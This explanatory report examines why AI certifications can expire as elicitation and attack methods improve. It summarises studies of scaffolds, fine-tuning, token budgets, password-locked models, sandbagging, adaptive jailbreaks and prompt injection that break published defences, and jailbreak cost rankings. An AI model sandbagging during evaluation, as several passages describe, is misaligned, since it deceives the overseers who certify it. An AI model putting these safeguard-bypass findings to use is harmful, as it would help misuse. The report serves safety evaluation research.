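# Re-testing certified AI models as elicitation and attack methods improve

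## What an AI certification claims and why it can expire while the model stays the same

An AI certification is a dated, recorded judgement that an AI model is acceptable for a stated use. A regulator, an auditor, a military authority or the company that built the model can issue one. Developers often write a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. A signed-off safety case serves as a certification even if nobody calls it one.

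An AI certification rests on tests run before it was issued, using the methods of that time. The model may then stay the same while researchers, hobbyists and criminals find better ways to draw out its capabilities, so a dangerous task that it failed in testing may be within its reach a year later. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) ties the judgement to a "deployment window", a fixed period of operation, and recommends that regulators reassess the system before extending that window, much as other industries renew their certificates. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, also has to deal with new attacks that emerge after a certificate is issued.

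### The frozen model and what people put around it

A modern AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers called weights. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe them as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a network. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly, and their final values are saved in a file. A frozen model is one whose weights have not changed since its certification. An auditor can confirm this by comparing a digital fingerprint of the file with the one on record.

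What a person can achieve with a model depends on how they use it as well as on the model file. Elicitation is any method that draws more capability out of a trained model. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists several: prompting the model to break a task into steps, giving it access to a command line or the internet, generating many answers and keeping the best, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it plan, use tools, keep notes and retry. More computing at run time also helps, and testers usually express it as a token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt.

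Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on chosen examples, also counts as elicitation, even though it changes the weights. Anyone who has the model file can fine-tune a copy while the certified original stays the same, and what the copy can do is still something a person got out of the certified model.

A safeguard is a measure that stops a model from giving harmful help, such as training the model to refuse, filtering requests and answers, or banning accounts. A jailbreak is an input or procedure that gets the model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and a universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests. A red team is a group of people or programs that attacks a system to test it.

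This report does not cover changes to the model, the product or its use. New weights make a new model, even if the developer keeps the old name. An operator who connects a certified model to a payment system has changed the product, and a hospital that uses a model certified for drafting letters to sort emergency patients has changed the use. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a separate trigger for such cases, which sends an existing model back for testing if the company enables fine-tuning, releases the weights or adds significant features, and the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. In all these cases somebody decided to make the change and could have told the certifier, whereas elicitation can improve without any decision by the operator. A scaffold is a change to the product if the operator installs it, but elicitation if a stranger publishes it and a user wraps it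 around the model.

### The inability claim and the safeguard claim

A certification against misuse can rest on one of two claims. The inability claim is that the model cannot do a dangerous task well enough to matter, even without safeguards. The safeguard claim is that the model could do the task, but its safeguards make that help too hard to obtain. Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) make the same distinction in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, calling the two kinds of safety case "inability" and "red teamed".

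*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) defines *inability* as being incapable of a task even when no human tries to prevent it. A tester therefore has to switch off the safeguards, or train a version that does not refuse, before measuring anything. Clymer and colleagues (2024) set out the usual steps for showing inability. A red team lists the strategies that could lead to a catastrophe if nothing restricted the model. It then designs proxy tasks, which are safer stand-ins chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the real strategies. The developer fine-tunes the model on human demonstrations of these tasks and shows that it still fails.

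The argument needs two more premises, and both can become false over time. The model must remain incapable throughout its deployment, and the red team must be competitive with the people who will later try to misuse the model. According to the same paper, a red team will probably not find the best scaffold for a given task. The paper's remedy is either to leave a safety margin wide enough to cover future scaffolds or to monitor scaffolding progress and withdraw the model if necessary, though withdrawal works only if the weights are secure.

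The safeguard claim is about how much effort it takes to get harmful help from a model, and which attackers could manage it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) imagines a developer that cannot claim inability, because its own tests show that the unprotected model would give meaningful help to a malicious user. A red team tries to get the model to fulfill a set of harmful requests. Each member's work yields a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent evading the safeguards, and the developer uses the curves to estimate how many would-be attackers would find the effort worthwhile. The attacker in this example is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues expect the required effort to change after release as more adversaries try, so they have the red team keep searching, using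 new jailbreaks as they circulate.

In June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names, which shows how much the two claims can differ for a single set of weights. Claude Fable 5, open to the general public, passes most requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, available to a small group of cyber defenders, has the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Nobody could certify Fable 5 as unable to help with cyberattacks, because Mythos 5 is the same model and Anthropic describes its cybersecurity capabilities as the strongest of any model. Anthropic also thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and aims instead to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them at scale.

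*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted this shift, with early cases resting on inability and later ones having to argue that dangerous capabilities would not lead to unacceptable harm. A certifier may well find both claims in one document, which might cite inability for one danger and safeguards for another. The distinction matters because better elicitation weakens an inability claim, while new jailbreaks weaken a safeguard claim. The two kinds of progress also compound, since a jailbreak that yielded mediocre help last year yields better help when combined with a better scaffold.

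### Why a passed test gives only a lower bound

The relation behind all this is short enough to write down. Let *M(t, b)* be the set of methods that are available at date *t* to an actor with budget *b*, where the budget covers money, time and skill. Let *r(m)* be the result the model gives under method *m*, for example the share of a fixed list of dangerous tasks that it completes. The risk that matters at date *t* is then

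*R(t, b)* = the maximum of *r(m)* over all *m* in *M(t, b)*.

In words, it is the worst result that anybody with that budget could get out of the model by any method available on that date. A tester at the certification date *t₀* tries only some of those methods, and the best result among them is a number *L*. For any later date *t₁*, with the same weights and the same safeguards,

*L* ≤ *R(t₀, b)* ≤ *R(t₁, b)*.

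The left-hand inequality holds because the tester tried only part of the set. The resulting shortfall, called the elicitation gap, is the difference between what a test drew out of a model and what the best available methods could draw out. The right-hand inequality holds because people generally don't forget a published method, so the set only grows. It grows even without new discoveries when cheaper computing brings an old method within budget *b*.

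Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that completing a task shows a model can do it, but failing is much weaker evidence that it can't, because there is no principled way to tell whether the tester got the best out of the model. They cite GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of one benchmark's software flaws in the original test and 71%, on a single attempt, after another team built a new scaffold. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that omits how testers elicited the capability is really a claim about a testing configuration. OpenAI likewise regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", and its later *Frontier Governance Framework* has the company record the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk may stop holding.

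The same relation applies to a safeguard claim, but with the budget an attacker needs. Let *C(t)* be the smallest budget at which some method available at date *t* gets the harmful help past the safeguards. If the safeguards don't change, *C(t)* can stay level or fall. The smallest budget with which a red team breaks the safeguards is an upper limit on *C(t₀)*, since somebody else may know a method that needs a smaller one. A red team that finds no break has not measured *C(t₀)*; it has shown only that it failed in the hours it spent. An outside bug bounty on Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK AI Security Institute, according to Anthropic, made progress towards one in a brief initial testing window.

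Suppose an auditor certifies a model only if it solves no more than 30% of a list of 100 dangerous tasks. At certification, the auditor tries a dozen prompts and two scaffolds. With the best combination the model solves 12%, so it passes. A year later, a university group publishes a new scaffold. The auditor runs it on the same weights, and the model solves 35%. The inability claim has failed, although the original test results are still correct.

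It is harder to say whether the certification was wrong on the day it was issued. If nobody had such a scaffold then, the certification was correct and has since expired. If some group was already using one in private, *R(t₀, b)* was above the limit from the start and the auditor had no way to know. The 35% is only a lower bound, but it is enough to show that the claim is now false, because a single method over the limit disproves it. If the new scaffold had reached 14%, the auditor would have learned only that the model was still under the limit for the methods tried so far.

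The inequalities apply to true success rates, but a tester sees only noisy estimates of them. If a tester tries forty prompts on a short list of tasks and reports the best score, that score partly reflects luck and tends to be too high. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) corrects its own estimates for this bias, and a tester can guard against it by running the winning method again on fresh tasks. The inequalities also assume that safeguards stay the same. If a developer patches a hosted model, earlier jailbreaks can stop working, which may lower the risk. *R* measures what the model yields, not the resulting harm, which may fall if the world's defences improve.

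A growing set of methods also doesn't have to raise the maximum. A weak enough model stays harmless under every scaffold anyone is likely to write. Clymer and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, judge GPT-2, a small early language model, unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Barnett and Thiergart say future models may need less scaffolding to work at full strength, though they call this very uncertain. If that happens, the gap at certification would shrink. The algebra gives only the direction of the drift, so finding its size requires measurement.

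### What a human could extract and what deployment could unlock

Testers use elicitation for two purposes that are easy to confuse because they involve much the same techniques. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the nonprofit AI safety group Redwood Research, distinguishes them. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most that a human adversary could get from the model by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning it. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates how dangerously the model itself might behave if something in its real-world inputs triggers behaviour that the tests did not. The main worry with the second kind is sandbagging, where a model performs below its ability during evaluation.

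Both purposes call for a stand-in at least as dangerous as what it replaces. A red team stands in for the human adversary, and the test is good if the red team is more capable than the adversary. Redwood gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who would outnumber the likely pool of lone terrorists and probably be more skilled. But no developer can hire a stand-in for the entire machine-learning research community over the coming years. The essay therefore proposes treating the deployment as a series of stationary periods, in which the model and its surroundings do not change, and repeating the evaluation as scaffolds and training methods advance. The red team can keep up with the terrorists because it reads the same publications.

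Barnett and Thiergart's position is closer to this one than it seems. They deny that tests can set a ceiling on capability, but they grant that testers could in principle assess misuse of an existing model if they reliably outperformed the attackers, for instance because only the testers had the weights and could fine-tune them. If the weights are public or stolen, testers lose nearly all of that advantage. A certifier can therefore hope only for a ceiling that applies to a stated date and a named adversary. The ceiling becomes less reliable as that date recedes, and it is not meant to cover a better-funded adversary such as a state.

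The other purpose is harder to achieve by repeating tests with newer scaffolds. Even if its use doesn't change, a frozen model can receive inputs in its third year that no tester thought of in its first, and a model that sandbags could do so again each time it is re-tested with current methods. Redwood Research thinks fine-tuning on the task would often remove the underperformance if the training penalises it, but calls the effectiveness of elicitation a messy empirical question. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that a model able to draw every distinction its evaluator draws, and more, can reproduce whatever the evaluator expects, however hard the questioning gets. On that view, the evaluator gains more by learning to see finer differences in the model's behaviour than by questioning it harder.

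## Estimate how much more capability new methods can draw out of the same model

The four main ways to raise a finished model's score are better prompts and tools, better scaffolds, fine-tuning, and more computing at run time. Published gains range from nothing measurable to a sixfold increase in the length of task a model can complete. The size of the gain depends a lot on how hard the first testers tried. Some of the gains come from comparing different checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in its training. Those results are less useful to a certifier, because a frozen model stays at one checkpoint.

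### Prompts and tools

A prompt can raise a model's score by changing its input, without changing its weights. A few solved examples show the model what kind of answer the task calls for. An instruction to work step by step makes it write down intermediate results, which it can then build on. Tools make up for particular weaknesses. A calculator does the arithmetic, a web browser supplies facts the model never learned, and a command line lets it run its own code and read any error messages.

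Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a general-knowledge test are not the same amount of progress, so gains from different methods are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted them into one unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase the computing spent on training to get the same improvement without the new method. Take a model that used an amount of computing *C* in training, and let *p\** be its score with the new method. Then estimate *C′*, the training computing that a model would need to reach *p\** without the method. The gain is

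*CEG* = *C′* / *C*.

Toolformer, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), is an example of the conversion. Its developers fine-tuned it to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. On tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, it beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and no such tools. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times as much computing to train and, because GPT-3 still did worse, the compute-equivalent gain is above 20. On question answering, Toolformer beat a model trained with about 7 times as much computing, which gives a lower figure for the same tools. The fine-tuning took roughly 0.1% as much computing as the original training.

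Most of the methods in the survey raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some raised them more than a twentyfold increase would have. On one language benchmark, putting a few solved examples in the prompt was equivalent to more than a 26-fold increase, with no change to the weights. Where a method needed fine-tuning, it typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues therefore expect many more people to be able to improve a frontier model than to train one.

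Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and have little confidence in the individual figures. Each figure also applies only to particular benchmarks. Fine-tuning a model on human instructions and preferences produced a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions but none on many other language tests. A gain of 20 on arithmetic therefore does not make a certified model match one twenty times larger in every respect. The survey also leaves open how much several methods would yield together, though a determined user would combine them.

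### Scaffolds

In March 2024 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, tried to separate what a developer's own tuning adds from what outsiders can add later. It gave GPT-4 a set of 195 fairly easy agent tasks, such as building a small web server or looking up the answer to a research question. The raw model, which had only its initial training, completed 5% of them. The June 2023 release completed 30% with much the same simple scaffold, a gain of 26 percentage points before rounding. OpenAI had post-trained the release, which means training the raw model further to make it a usable assistant, so this part of the study compares different checkpoints.

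METR then kept the June release unchanged and improved the agent around it. It added tools, reworked the prompts, and had a fine-tuned copy of the model rate eight possible actions at every step. The success rate rose 8 percentage points to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that outsiders cannot easily raise a model's ability dramatically once someone has competently tuned it for agent work. It still expected substantial further gains to be possible, because it had tried only some of the obvious techniques and could fine-tune only through OpenAI's restricted service.

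*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger gap on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with tests that check each repair. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, solved about 33% of the problems with a deliberately simple scaffold that provided a command line, a Python interpreter, a file editor and at most 50 messages. The best public scaffold known to use the same model solved 62.2%.

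Pimpale and colleagues do not say which version of the model produced the higher score. Their 33% score is for the October 2024 version, and the June 2024 version scored 27% with the same scaffold. The gap is 29 points if the leaderboard entry used the October version and 35 if it used the June one, so the difference between versions cannot explain it. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab also reached 57.4% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet by using more compute on each problem. Anthropic noted at the time that scores on this benchmark vary significantly with the scaffold.

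Many teams had competed to build the best scaffolds, which had knowledge of the benchmark built into them, such as separate prompts for isolating a bug and for writing a test. Pimpale and colleagues found a much smaller gap between light and heavy elicitation on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, which they thought was probably because far less effort had gone into elicitation there. A certifier's private list of dangerous tasks will have attracted even less outside effort, so a small known gap on that list is only weak evidence that the real gap is small.

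In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models on the same tasks and changed only the scaffold around each model. GAIA is a benchmark of general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. The three scaffolds were a plain loop of thinking and acting; a team of planner, actor and rater; and a written plan followed by its execution. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with the plain loop and 84% with the team. This 28-point difference excludes runs that a software fault spoiled. If those runs count as failures, the largest difference for Opus on the harder questions is 14 points. GPT-5.5's score varied by only 6 points.

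The plain loop also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, which shared the same set. In Starace's statistical model, those two scaffolds gave Opus nearly the same advantage over the plain loop, so the tools may account for much of the 28 points.

Comparisons of mature coding scaffolds find much smaller gains. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested seven models in three scaffolds and repeated runs with nothing changed to measure how much scores vary by chance. On a set of about 450 software problems, eight of the twelve differences between two scaffolds on the same model were within 5 points. On the 45 hardest problems, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of about as many tasks as rerunning the same one. But one scaffold, OpenCode, trailed by 8 to 9 points on one model and led a rival by 14 on another. Liu and Han point out that most earlier comparisons rest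 on single runs, although scores from ten runs of one unchanged setup have spread by up to 6 points. They also had to cut off internet access because, in 71% of early attempts by some models, the agent had downloaded the published fix, which can raise a score without revealing any new ability.

Other results from 2026 mostly agree. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) reports differences in success rate of at most 8 points and a 40-fold difference in token cost.

 

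In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR tested whether the coding scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI optimise for their own models would lengthen the time horizons it had measured with its own general scaffolds. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Neither product lengthened the horizons; Anthropic's Claude Code beat METR's simple loop in 50.7% of statistical resamples, and OpenAI's Codex beat METR's scaffold in 14.5%. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found notable improvements from the same two products, but it compared them with a minimal scaffold and used tasks that require a lot of exploration before any work starts.

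*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the certifier's situation. The researchers ran one fixed model under 35 successive releases of the same scaffold, Qwen Code, on 50 software problems. Later releases brought no statistically significant gain in problems solved and used nearly twice as many tokens. A test on only 50 problems could have missed a gain of a few percentage points, but the result suggests that scaffold development does not necessarily improve an old model's performance.

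The large and small differences are compatible if most of the gain comes from replacing a poor scaffold with a competent one. Liu and Han cite a comparison by Zheng and colleagues in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. In METR's 2024 tests, two popular open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's simplest agent with the same model. If a certifier's scaffold cuts off the model's replies or loses track of long tasks, the next competent tester will find a large gain just by avoiding that fault. Between good scaffolds, the differences on ordinary software work are usually in single digits. That may be a poor guide to dangerous tasks, since GPT-4 Turbo's far larger gain from a new scaffold came on a test of exploiting software flaws.

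### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can make a model readily do something it previously did only rarely or only with the right prompt. METR's 26 points are a rough estimate of how much a raw model can gain from this. A developer that has already fine-tuned its model has already obtained much of that gain, but a certifier judging a raw model with public weights should assume that someone else will fine-tune it.

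Nobody knows the most an ordinary model can do, so it is hard to tell how much an elicitation method misses. Researchers get around this by hiding an ability on purpose. They train a "password-locked" model to answer correctly when the prompt contains a password and wrongly when it does not. A tester then tries to recover the ability without the password and compares the result with the model's score with the password, which measures the full hidden ability.

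*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover a model's locked ability, even when the demonstrations came from a narrow subject area. Testers who had no demonstrations but could judge the model's answers could often recover the ability with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, though this was somewhat less reliable.

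A harder version of the test adds circuit breaking, which *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes as extra training that makes the model's internal activity, as well as its answers, differ when the password is absent. On multiple-choice questions about weapons of mass destruction, prompting still recovers the hidden knowledge from models with and without circuit breaking. Giving the model solved examples and writing the opening of its answer both help, and they work better together. On programming tasks, prompting fails against the circuit-broken model, and only fine-tuning works, either on demonstrations or to train away refusals. Steering, which edits a model's internal activity while it runs, does poorly even on the multiple-choice questions.

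Fine-tuning is therefore the most trustworthy of these methods for supporting a claim that a model lacks a capability. Prompting is a weaker substitute, especially when the dangerous task is open-ended. A certifier who can only chat with the model cannot rule out capabilities that someone with the weights could recover. However, the evidence comes from artificial cases, and *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* warns that natural elicitation failures may look different.

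### More computing at run time

Using more tokens can help in two ways. A longer attempt gives the model room to explore and to notice and fix its mistakes, while several separate attempts raise the chance that one succeeds. Both leave the weights unchanged and require money more than skill from the operator.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published several studies of this effect in 2026. For one of them, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the company Irregular each ran their private cybersecurity tests with far larger token budgets than usual. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let models solve an additional 8% or so of AISI's tasks. The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. At the 50-million-token limit, an average run cost around $10, and the most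 expensive cost less than $60.

Longer attacks show the same pattern. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models on two simulated networks, with a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the same model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no plateau. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps on the corporate network with 10 million tokens, and a 59% gain would take it to between 15 and 16. The study also found that the average at 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 steps to 9.8 in eighteen months, but that compares two different models, GPT-4o and Opus 4.6.

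AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the effect as a time horizon, here the length of narrow cyber task a model completes 80% of the time. One recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to around 4 hours with 50 million. A low token cap limits performance most on long tasks, because agents need more tokens for tasks that would take a person longer. Models needed at least 30 million tokens to finish one cyber range that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

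Gains outside cybersecurity are less consistent. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models one simple scaffold, budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens and almost unlimited chances to resubmit an answer. They compared the results with scores at the budgets that published evaluations typically allow. Scores rose by an average of about 12 points on both FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge across many disciplines, though the gains varied widely. Two software benchmarks gained at most slightly more than 1 point, because published tests of them already allow up to 7 or 16 million tokens. AISI reports a rise of about 25% on the same two benchmarks when the starting budget is 1 million tokens, so the apparent gain depends heavily on the budget used in the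 earlier test.

Going from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added only 0.3 points on HealthBench, which scores answers to medical questions against criteria that physicians wrote. All six models levelled off within the usual token budget. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent.

Repeated attempts can still improve results beyond this plateau. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same total budget into ten separate attempts, the chance that at least one answer cleared a fixed quality mark rose from 50% to 78%. Somebody still has to recognise the good answer, which may be harder for a novice than for a physician. The same caution applies to their other scores, because a task counts as solved if any of the model's submissions was correct.

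AISI's horizon figures allow a rough calculation of what cheaper tokens do for a frozen model. Twenty times the tokens gave six times the horizon. Suppose that the horizon *H* follows a power law in the token budget *B*, so that *H* is proportional to *B*^α. Then

α = ln 6 / ln 20 ≈ 0.6.

If the price of tokens falls to a quarter, the same budget buys four times as many, and the horizon at constant cost grows by a factor of 4^0.6, or about 2.3. The horizon then rises from 40 minutes to about 92 without any change to the weights or any new method.

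Some power law will pass through any two such points, so these figures cannot show whether the assumption is right. AISI's trend for frontier models, which rises from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours over the same range of budgets, gives a similar exponent of 0.65, but it was fitted across several models. On a benchmark like HealthBench, the exponent would be close to zero, and cheaper tokens would not raise the score.

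Price may also matter less than the first tester's token limit. In an example from Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, a novice attacker has a budget of $30,000, which at $10 a run would pay for about 3,000 runs at the 50-million-token limit. If a certifier stopped at 2.5 million tokens, such an attacker could already have reached the 4-hour horizon on the day of certification. A re-test that found this a year later would have closed a gap in the original elicitation and would not be evidence of progress since then.

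### What is left in older and well-tuned models

The table marks which of the main comparisons hold the weights fixed.

| Comparison | Gain | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues: Toolformer against GPT-3 | More than 20 times the training computing | Different models, one of them fine-tuned to use tools |
| METR: raw GPT-4 against the June 2023 release | 26 points | Different checkpoints |
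| METR: simple against elaborate agent | 8 points, not significant | Fixed, with a fine-tuned copy to rate actions |
| Pimpale and colleagues: simple against best public scaffold | About 29 points | Same model name, version behind the higher score not stated |
| Starace: three scaffolds on GAIA | Up to 28 points for Opus 4.7, or 14 with faulty runs included | Fixed |
| Liu and Han: three coding scaffolds | Mostly within 5 points, up to 14 | Fixed |
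| Ben Sghaier and colleagues: 35 releases of one scaffold | No significant gain | Fixed |
| Password-locked models after fine-tuning | Often most of the hidden ability | Changed in a copy |
| AISI: 10 million against 100 million tokens on cyber ranges | Up to 59% | Fixed |
| AISI: 2.5 million against 50 million tokens on cyber tasks | About 40 minutes to about 4 hours | Fixed |

These studies mostly compare methods that existed at the same time, and none re-tested a model from one year with the best methods of the next. Any forecast of future gains therefore has to use the gap between today's weak and strong methods as a proxy for the gap between today's methods and future ones.

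That stand-in may be too pessimistic for an older model. AISI and Irregular found that models from before November 2025 gained less from large budgets. Many earlier models levelled off quickly because they lost track of what they were doing or could not recover from a failure. METR's GPT-4 agents stopped improving by 500,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models that McFadyen and colleagues tested levelled off sooner than the later ones. However, older models tended to gain more than newer ones from separate attempts.

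METR suggested that a competently tuned model has little capability left to elicit, and this has held up fairly well for coding scaffolds. In METR's 2026 tests, raising Opus 4.5's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens also barely changed its time horizon on software tasks. The suggestion fits other results less well. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. Among Anthropic's models, this was true on the easier questions, but on the harder ones the most capable model, Opus 4.7, gained the most from its scaffold. AISI also finds that newer models gain more from extra tokens.

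A certifier can therefore be somewhat reassured by the early plateau of a model from 2024, but should not expect newer models to plateau in the same way as they age. The early models levelled off because they were bad at long tasks. A model that can already make good use of 50 million tokens when it is certified will still be able to do so when it is old, and the tokens may cost less by then.

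## Estimate how much cheaper new attacks make it to get past the safeguards

A safeguard claim can fail even if nobody elicits any new capability from the model. A certifier who relies on such a claim needs to know how hard it is to get past the safeguards on the day of certification, and needs a way to notice when it becomes easier.

### Why a cost says more than a success rate

Most published tests of safeguards report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this rate can leave out how much effort the attack took. Suppose one model writes a defamatory article when first asked, and another refuses nine times before complying on the tenth attempt. If the test allows ten attempts, the success rate is 100% for both models, although the second took ten times the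 effort. In the paper's experiments with Qwen2.5, a family of downloadable models, one automated attack eventually succeeded on 99% of requests against the smallest version and 97% against a version 14 times larger. However, reaching a 50% success rate took about 2.5 times as much computing on the larger version.

In classical computer security, a system's work factor is the effort needed to break it. Ehghaghi and colleagues want the same measure for language models, and argue that defenders should try to make attacks take more resources than realistic attackers have, instead of aiming for perfect robustness. Certifiers have little choice but to accept this, because a rule that safeguards must be unbreakable would have failed every system the UK AI Security Institute had tested. The institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it had found a universal jailbreak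 for each one.

A tester who has only a success rate can often turn it into a cost. *TRACE* (2026) divides the average effort spent on each request, including the failures, by the success rate:

cost per success = average effort / success rate.

A red team that averages 30 minutes per request and succeeds with 10% of them spends an average of five hours per success. If a new technique raises the success rate to 50% with the same time per request, the average drops to one hour. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) instead changes the score so that a success counts for less the more steps it took.

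These averages suit attacks that start afresh with each request. With a universal jailbreak, nearly all the effort goes into finding it and very little into reusing it, so the figure to record is the cost of finding the first one.

The time an attack takes also depends on the attacker, and AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its own experts. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that costs also differ by subject, by up to fivefold between categories of harm within one model. A certification should therefore specify the time, attacker, access and subject, as in "At least 40 hours for an experienced red-teamer with ordinary paid access, on requests about biological weapons". A later red team could show that claim to be false, whereas a promise of "robust safeguards" gives it nothing to check.

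### Why old attacks are a poor guide to new ones

Developers train their models on published attacks and build filters to catch them. A certifier could cheaply run a fixed list of known attacks every year and compare the scores, but a low success rate may show only that the developer had prepared for those attacks.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Some defences were designed to stop jailbreaks, and others to stop prompt injection, in which instructions planted in a web page or file hijack a model working for somebody else. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The adapted attacks got past all 12 defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

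Two defences that rely on better-worded instructions let through as little as 1% of a fixed set of attacks but more than 95% of adapted attacks. For a model trained to resist prompt injection, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. The most resistant of four filters failed 71% of the time. In a red-teaming contest, more than 500 participants collectively succeeded in every scenario. An automated search succeeded 69% of the time on a selected subset.

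Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break, so their results don't include the cost of an attack. The results also don't show a defence getting weaker over time, since a jump from 1% to 95% compares two sets of attacks, not two dates. They do show that the original figures were almost no guide to how a defence would perform against an attacker who had studied it. One defence failed 76% of the time against an attack that used no knowledge of how it worked, and 95% of the time once the attacker knew its design. Leaving a safeguard unchanged gives attackers more time to learn its design.

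Adaptive attacks also succeed far more often than fixed ones against commercial models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) ran automated attacks on Anthropic's models and counted a success only if at least four of five judge models rated the answer harmful. Fixed attacks worked in 80 of nearly 47,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and in 17 of nearly 47,000 on Fable 5 (0.04%). An attack that adjusted to the model's replies worked on 8.5% of 7,826 requests with Opus 4.8 and 5.0% with Fable 5. The comparison is not at equal effort, because an adaptive attempt involves several queries, but the successes usually came within the first one or two rounds of revision. A certifier who ran only the fixed attacks would have given both models nearly perfect scores.

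Franco later tested Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1. The two kinds of attack used on all the models succeeded in 8.2% of attempts against Fable 5.1, compared with 2.7% against Fable 5, so a certification of the older model's safeguards should not pass automatically to the newer one. But some of the rise may come from a change in the model that wrote the attacks, which Franco replaced because it was no longer the strongest available. Testing the old Fable 5 against the new attacker would be most useful to a certifier, because it would show how far an existing model's safeguards had weakened as attack tools improved.

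It is still worth testing safeguards against a fixed list of attacks, because a failure shows that attackers can get past a safeguard without inventing anything new, for example by using attacks that have been public for a year.

### What published costs show

In July 2026, FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, used fixed attacks in this way to rank four flagship models by what they cost to break. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) combined 67 attack components, mostly from public sources, into 1,500 candidate attacks. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. A candidate counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five domains, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

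| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert choices | Average cost per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |

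Skill made a large difference. About 6% of the random candidates worked against Grok, compared with 77% of the expert's. Against Gemini, the shares were about 2% and 46%. The costs cover only random search and assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit.

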